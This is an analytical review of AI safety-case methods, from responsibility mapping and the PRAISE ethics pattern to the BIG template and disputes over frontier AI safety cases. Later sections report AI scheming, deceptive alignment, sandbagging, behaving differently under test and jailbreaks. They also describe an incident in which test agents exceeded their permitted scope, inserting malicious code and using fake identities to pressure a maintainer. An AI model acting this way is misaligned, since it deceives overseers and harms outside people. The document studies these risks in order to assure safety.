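Many researchers respond to opaque systems by asking for explanations. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, warn that giving an explanation is different from facing the consequences, and that different people may have to do each. After an accident, an engineer may have to give evidence in court although the legal duty to the victim was the employer's. There are also different kinds of explanation. When a system recommends insulin, technical methods can help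 people describe which facts about the patient counted most and estimate what would have changed the recommendation. They cannot give the reason insulin is right for this patient, for instance that simpler treatments have failed. A person has to give that reason, and Porter and colleagues worry that people will hide behind the technical data to avoid doing so. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly distinguishes who is to blame from who must pay compensation, and argues that answering each question requires different information.

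*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for distinguishing senses of responsibility and drawing them as diagrams. Each statement has the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the actor is an AI system, a person or an institution. "Responsible" can mean four things. A faulty detector can help cause a crash, a test engineer can have the task of finding the fault, the manufacturer can be legally liable, and a manager who knowingly ignored the fault can deserve moral blame. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be liable or blameworthy, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. Anyone investigating liability or blame therefore has to look beyond the AI system to people and institutions.

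In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object to her alone carrying criminal liability. They describe her as a "liability sink", meaning the person nearest the accident who absorbs liability for a much longer chain of decisions.

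In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) developed a method for engineers to use before anything goes wrong. It adds the four kinds of responsibility to an older notation for mapping who does which tasks in a critical system. Analysts map the tasks and resources of everyone involved, from software developers to operators, then search the map for problems using prompts adapted from earlier methods that looked for unassigned or duplicated duties. Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the Tempe crash and on a system that predicts which other illnesses a diabetes patient may develop. They say a developer could include the analysis in a safety case to show due diligence, and that it might serve as a defence after an accident. This creates an awkward incentive, since a company that draws its own map could assign a difficult task to the operator and later use the map to defend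 itself. The 2023 framework offers some protection by requiring that a task be achievable in practice, which rules out expecting a driver to take over instantly.

### PRAISE

A map of duties does not show whether the system is fair to the people it affects. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* with PRAISE, an argument pattern written in GSN. Its top claim is that using a given system for a given purpose in a given context will be ethically acceptable. They define a use as ethically acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

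The argument about justice directly supports the top claim. In it, developers claim that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable limits on human autonomy fall fairly across everyone affected. Three further arguments feed into it, and each produces a table of the groups concerned:

- The argument about benefit records what each group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them.
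- The argument about harm does the same for risks, including loss of privacy and loss of work as well as injury.
- The argument about human autonomy covers manipulation, deception, consent and people's ability to stop the system.

Transparency supports all of these by giving people enough information to check the claims.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. Once the tables are complete, the team looks for unacceptable combinations of risk and benefit. No group may bear risk without benefit. If pedestrians risk being hit and gain nothing, or human taxi drivers may lose their jobs without meaningful compensation, someone has to change the service or its surroundings, or compensate the affected group. A group that bears risk and gains very little also needs more benefit or compensation. If the team cannot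 remove such a combination, the working assumption is that the service should not go ahead. The team also checks that the service will not entrench inequalities, for example by being hard for disabled people to use.

This test is valuable because an overall sum of benefits and risks can hide a group that bears risk without benefit. But it is hard to apply consistently because the team has to decide how much benefit counts as "minimal", such as how much cleaner the air must be for pedestrians. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled measures for non-financial benefits, non-physical harms or limits on autonomy. They also leave open how far to extend the list of affected groups, which could include people who mine the raw materials and people not yet born.

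The team settles the remaining trade-offs by reflective equilibrium. In *Mind the Gaps*, the panel that judged design scenarios had nothing to gain. In PRAISE, the affected groups take part themselves or through representatives they trust, alongside specialists from several disciplines. The participants move between their intuitions, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts, and propose changes until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. For the robo-taxi, residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse, and the taxi drivers might get retraining. An independent person, such as an ethicist, attends to stop the richest and most powerful parties from dominating.

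PRAISE does not cover responsibility. Porter and colleagues thought responsibility needed its own methods, particularly from law, and expected to connect a separate argument about it to PRAISE later.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, March 2025) combines the York methods into one template with four modules. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety openly against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects the ethical, social and technical claims, so that a change in one leads engineers to revisit the others. A grounded argument ties AI-specific evidence, such as dataset completeness, to established safety practice, such as hazard analysis.

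| Module | What developers claim | Starting point | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Use of the system is ethically acceptable | PRAISE | Top of the safety case |
| AI system safety | The whole system is safe enough throughout its life | SACE | AI ethics |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements given to it | AMLAS | AI system safety |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Early proposals for frontier AI | AI system safety |

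One ethics argument can rest on several system arguments, for example when an aviation service has equipment both on the ground and in the air. A system argument can also rest on several model arguments. If developers adapt a general-purpose model for a particular job, they can link the argument for the adapted model to the argument for the original.

There is a good case for placing safety under ethics, though it may look odd to an engineer. Deciding that a risk is acceptable already involves asking what people gain from it. Autonomy matters for safety too, since a nurse who cannot overrule a system cannot guard against its mistakes. But many regulators have authority over safety and not over jobs or fairness. A dispute about compensation for taxi drivers could leave the safety case incomplete even if the engineering is sound, and it is unclear which regulator would resolve it.

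### A constructed example

This case and its figures are invented. A hospital adapts a language model to read the notes nurses type when patients arrive at the emergency department, and to suggest how urgently each patient needs care.

The hospital begins with the ethics argument. The assistant should reduce waiting times for most patients. But patients who speak through an interpreter tend to have shorter, vaguer notes, so the assistant is more likely to underrate them. They would bear extra risk for little benefit, so the claim about justice fails. The hospital therefore decides to use the assistant only if it is acceptably safe for these patients as a separate group.

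In the system argument, engineers identify the hazard that an urgent patient waits too long because a nurse accepts a rating that is too low. They require nurses to record their own rating first, and they add an alarm for dangerous vital signs that works independently of the assistant. With these controls in place, they allow the assistant to underrate no more than 2% of urgent patients, a limit that applies separately to patients with and without an interpreter.

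The limit becomes a requirement in the model argument. Developers have to collect enough notes from interpreted consultations to adapt and test the model. Independent testers then try it on notes from 1,000 urgent patients.

| Urgent patients | Notes tested | Rated too low | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an interpreter | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| With an interpreter | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |

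The overall figure is within the limit, and a team that started from the model alone might have accepted it. Because the requirement came from a claim about fairness, the testers can see that the assistant fails. The hospital could stop using it for interpreted consultations, but those patients might then wait longer while others move ahead of them, which raises the original objection again. Collecting more data and retraining is probably better. The hospital would also need a larger test, because it takes about 150 notes with no errors to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%.

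The hospital also depends on the company that supplies the underlying language model. If the company replaces that model, the test results no longer apply to the assistant nurses are using, and the hospital has to repeat the tests.

### Evidence and disputed trade-offs

Nobody can tell from an invented case whether real teams could do this work at a reasonable cost. Habli and colleagues describe their template as undeveloped, meaning developers must still supply the details and evidence. They illustrate it with eight examples, but these come from different systems. For the ethics argument, they use a robot that helps people dress at home, with rules about privacy and dignity. For the system argument, one example is the wildfire satellite, which must identify 95% of the active fires it captures and locate fires to within 200 metres. Another concerns nurses who give drugs before a doctor has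 written the prescription, as they sometimes must in an emergency. An AI tool that required an electronic prescription would get in their way.

Each example makes part of the template more believable, but none traces a single system from a claim about fairness down to a test result. The sepsis model comes closest, since Habli and colleagues trace a clinical hazard to a change in training and then to a measured improvement. However, they do not develop a higher-level ethical argument about which patients bear the remaining risk. BIG also has no separate module for the responsibility argument that PRAISE left for later, although Habli and colleagues present the traceable links between claims as a basis for accountability.

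They say that case studies of real AI systems are urgently needed. The University of York's promotional page, *The BIG Argument*, is less cautious and describes the approach as enabling the safe deployment of frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a later work on frontier AI, cites the template. Neither a citation nor an endorsement from the university that developed the template tests whether it works. A better test would be a full safety case for one real system, with outsiders checking whether the ethics argument led to any change that an ordinary safety analysis would have missed.

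Such a case would also have to deal with continuing disagreement. In the triage example, a patients' group might want the hospital to wait until the assistant works equally well for everyone. Doctors might reply that most patients could get faster care now. Both positions are reasonable, and PRAISE has no vote or tie-break to decide between them. On a strict reading of the pattern, the claim about justice lacks support without agreement, so the hospital should not deploy the assistant. That gives every group with a reasonable objection a veto and overlooks patients harmed by waiting under the present arrangements.

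Regulators are the obvious candidates to decide. Habli and colleagues allow them to accept trade-offs on behalf of the people affected, and Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* describes governments and authorities as representing society's expectations about residual risk when they write standards. Porter and colleagues expect most trade-offs to depend on the setting, so a standard may be too general to settle them. Burton and colleagues wanted regulators to oversee reflective equilibrium directly, but recognised that this would be a significant change for most of them. Unless regulators take on that role, the organisation that wants to use the system will probably decide.

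## Frontier AI and the dispute over its safety cases

The language model behind the invented triage assistant could probably also write computer code or answer questions about chemistry. Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, and companies build them without settling what people will use them for. Safety engineers normally start with how a system will be used, so they and the AI developers disagree about how much anyone can show about such a model in advance, and about what to call the result.

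### Habli's definition of AI safety

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He wants the people affected to help judge which risks are unacceptable, as they do in PRAISE. By harm he mainly means physical and psychological harm. He thinks engineers should also consider discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions where these affect safety, whether or not they count as safety problems. He treats unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event.

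The word "use" makes safety depend on context, which for Habli includes connected software, the physical surroundings, the people who work with the system and even the staff shortages that lead an organisation to rely on it too heavily. With a narrow system, engineers can name a hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and try to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. He says that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and that the organisations adopting the models often lack the access needed to make the estimate themselves.

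Habli complains that people in the field knowingly play down serious safety problems that already exist and have an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats". The same paper also warns that uncontrolled use of powerful models might cause a catastrophe. He supports the complaint with a single citation, to an article in *Science*, and his definition does not settle the matter. Human extinction would be a harm, and whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on how likely it is, which he does not try to estimate.

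### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name the two ways of working in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Upstream safety concerns what a model can do, such as evade human control or help someone make a bioweapon, and what its developer does about it. Downstream safety concerns a particular system in use, such as a ship whose crew relies on a model to plan voyages.

Google DeepMind's upstream framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds beyond which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company adds safeguards. OpenAI's framework covers a similar list of dangers. McDermid and colleagues point out that these dangers are not hazards in the engineer's sense, and compare them to what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

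McDermid and colleagues also compare failure rates. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, while "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, have succeeded tens of percent of the time in tests. They add that how much this gap matters depends on the context of use. That is true of many failures, but context limits the harm from a jailbreak less than the harm from a faulty valve. For example, someone who jailbreaks a recipe assistant built on a frontier model may gain access to whatever information about explosives that model can provide.

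The car industry has tried analysing parts without knowing their use, which one of its standards allows for a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on an electric motor that could have been treated this way. A manufacturer might fit one motor to the rear axle, one to each wheel, or some mixture. Covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

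McDermid and colleagues therefore want upstream developers to report the general ways in which a model goes wrong, so that downstream engineers can ask what each means in their application. For example, a model may perform poorly in conditions that differ from its training data. For a car trained on French roads and sold in Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs have the same meanings and sizes. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and say that manual analysis could not keep up with the number of applications. They would also divide the work between regulators. A maritime agency would assess the voyage planner, and a national AI regulator would look at dangers across sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing together.

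### The general-purpose module

The BIG argument's module for general-purpose models is the upstream part of the template. Habli and colleagues adapted it from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for frontier AI. *Safety Cases* describes four kinds of argument, and a developer would rely on different ones as models become more capable.

| Argument | What the developer claims |
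|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting |
| Control | Existing safeguards would prevent such an outcome |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges that the model poses no catastrophic risk |

To support a claim of inability, developers ask red teams of experts to try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and they also assess how capable those experts are. McDermid and colleagues doubt that this can be strong evidence when nobody fully understands the model. They have even less confidence in deference to an AI adviser. An adviser trained on the same data as the model may have the same blind spots, which engineers call a common mode failure, and the model might learn to game its evaluation. They also liken the adviser's task to the halting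 problem, the provably impossible task of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. This objection is weaker, because an adviser could be useful without being right about every possible model.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments by how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three, and they concluded that strong arguments for very powerful systems would probably need research advances. The BIG template shows developers where such an argument would fit in a safety case, but they still have to come up with the argument.

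Habli and colleagues make one exception to their emphasis on context, holding that developers must rule out some behaviours in every setting, such as a model hiding its conduct during tests. This is sensible because nearly all the evidence about a model comes from tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, neither a hospital nor a shipping company can rely on the results to predict how it will behave in use.

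### The critique of 2026

Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticize existing work on frontier AI more directly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They use the term "alignment safety cases" for safety cases developed by frontier AI companies and by alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These researchers justify safety cases partly by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that this record supports the new safety cases only if developers borrow the methods that produced it. They argue that developers who borrow none are only presenting evidence at the time of release and should say so.

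The paper's reasoning is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's tone suggests. The paper acknowledges that all the work it surveys draws on safety-critical industries in some form, so the dispute is about how much that work borrows. The record of safety cases also gives weak support to either side, since Sujan and Habli had earlier admitted that nobody has conclusive evidence that safety cases improve outcomes. AI developers could instead defend a safety case by showing that it helps outsiders find mistakes.

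Feakins, Habli and Morgan mainly object that alignment safety cases justify a model only when it is about to be released. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, deliberately focus on deployment decisions, though they say their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. For a language model, the equivalent decisions include what to remove from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

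They also find claims without arguments. One published template cites evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. They consider the hazard analysis thin because researchers have not settled which events to include or who should decide. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A fuller preprint of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes hazardous only when the expected damage reaches such a threshold.

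The preprint also raises the problem that the severity of an existential catastrophe might seem infinite. Since risk depends on severity as well as likelihood, any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan suggest that the ALARP rule eases this problem, because a company may stop when further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the severity is infinite, no measure could cost too much. The rule needs a finite figure for severity, which the preprint does not propose.

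Habli had recently taken a different position on one proposal. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a red team should write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case and that regulators should read both. In January 2025, McDermid, Jia and Habli thought this might have considerable merit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them.

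Feakins, Habli and Morgan sketch a safety argument in GSN to show a better approach. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a given operational context. Under this claim, the argument addresses two dangers. The model could give out information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The developer has to show sufficient controls for each danger during development, at deployment and afterwards.

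The sketch still has placeholders where its evidence should be. Filtering the training data is supposed to produce "an X% decrease" in harmful outputs, and red teams are supposed to need more than "X hours" to find a jailbreak. This is normal in a template, but the hard part of a real case would be saying what value of X is enough, and the sketch gives no guidance on this. Its lowest claims also rest directly on evidence, much like the cyberattack claim that the paper criticises. Feakins, Habli and Morgan can fairly answer that their lowest claims are narrower than "no risk" and so need less explanation.

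### Replies and objections

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls the criticised researchers' work "immensely influential", finds significant rigour in their evaluations and notes that some later papers do discuss development and risk assessment. But it faults one of those papers for proposing a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because this splits up a process that engineers should assess as a whole. York's own template also has separate modules, although it links them explicitly.

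Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies only to the kind they also reject. This answer is incomplete because a company that gathers evidence from the start may still be gathering it to support the conclusion it wants, which was Leveson's complaint about safety cases in 2011.

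Engineering methods also tend to assume that nothing is trying to make the system fail. That is reasonable for a valve, but a malicious user searches for a prompt that will make an AI system fail, and a deceptive model might misbehave only when unobserved. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate. They use this separation to argue against a proposal for a "national security safety case", but it also complicates their own sketch, because both of the dangers it covers can involve an adversary.

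In an example from their paper, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported cutting the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins, Habli and Morgan suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But at a rate of 1%, a model that performed 300 independent tasks would have about a 95% chance of scheming at least once. The true rate could be higher if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

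Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the older methods are insufficient on their own because they rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of frontier AI discover many of a model's abilities after training it, so they cannot list every hazard beforehand. They often have no agreed right answer to test against, and may argue only that the model is no worse than what people use now. A supplier can also change the model in ways the system owner does not control. Lee and colleagues still want safety cases, and offer templates that developers would update as evaluations reveal new abilities.

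Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) concede part of this in *What's Your Context*. They apply the BIG argument to general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings and acknowledge that the way such models are developed can exceed the limits of established, context-specific methods.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The company claims that a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as what oversight it is under) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

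Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Bloomfield had helped to develop structured safety cases in the 1990s. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little contact with the company. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It covered "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

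The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying bad code, although that loss is below their own threshold. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could do the same, but the CrowdStrike crash contradicts Google DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

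Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. The company had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against the safety case. In one, they argued that testing the finished product cannot justify deployment without evidence about how the company developed it and manages safety. This is close to the main charge in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

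Their standard was demanding for a document that may never have supported a deployment decision, and they attribute its gaps to the state of the field. They also praise its unusually explicit structure, which let them identify the steps they disputed. Their experience partly supports both sides. The safety case had serious gaps by engineering standards, but it was useful to critics, and the counter-cases served much the same purpose as the risk cases that Feakins, Habli and Morgan dismissed.

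### What the companies publish

Frontier AI companies use different names for their safety documents. Google DeepMind called its scheming document a safety case, and an earlier version of its framework included safety cases among its safeguards for some dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also included safety cases in its 2024 policy. However, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed documents called "sabotage risk reports" in October 2025 and March 2026, and in November 2026 it reviewed another risk report, from August. Greenblatt had recommended that companies use risk reports instead of safety cases to be transparent.

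OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards, and issued one for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Feakins, Habli and Morgan see system cards as implicit evidence of risk reduction. The cards could become part of a safety case if OpenAI added an explicit argument for why the results are good enough and named who accepts the remaining risk.

Whether a document is called a safety case or a risk report matters less than whether readers can find its conclusion and challenge the steps that lead to it. A risk report may make it easier for a company to admit that a danger remains, but it can also leave readers to decide whether that danger is acceptable. Under Habli's definition of a safety case, someone must make that judgement openly.

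### An incident during testing

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had AI agents attempt two cybersecurity challenges in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, AISI (2026) found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI states that the targets were real people and organisations, that the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm.

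Neither model was commercially available in the configuration that AISI tested. A safety case written for release would not have covered the incident, which supports Feakins, Habli and Morgan's demand for an argument that begins during development. The incident is also hard to fit within Habli's definition, which concerns harm from the "use" of AI, unless engineers count a test as a use with its own environment and hazards.

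Analysing that context would have helped, because the agents had internet access and ran without their usual cyber safeguards, a combination that hazard analysts ought to question. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In all these cases, better isolation could have protected outsiders whatever the model was inclined to do.

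Isolation limits the damage, but engineers could not have predicted the behaviour from a description of the setting. The great majority of the 122 runs went as intended, and AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Downstream engineers therefore also need upstream evidence about how often a model exceeds its permission, from many settings and enough runs to catch rare behaviour.

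AISI has since changed its testing procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). A safety case for such tests would also have to consider people like the maintainer, who bore some of the risk without agreeing to take part.
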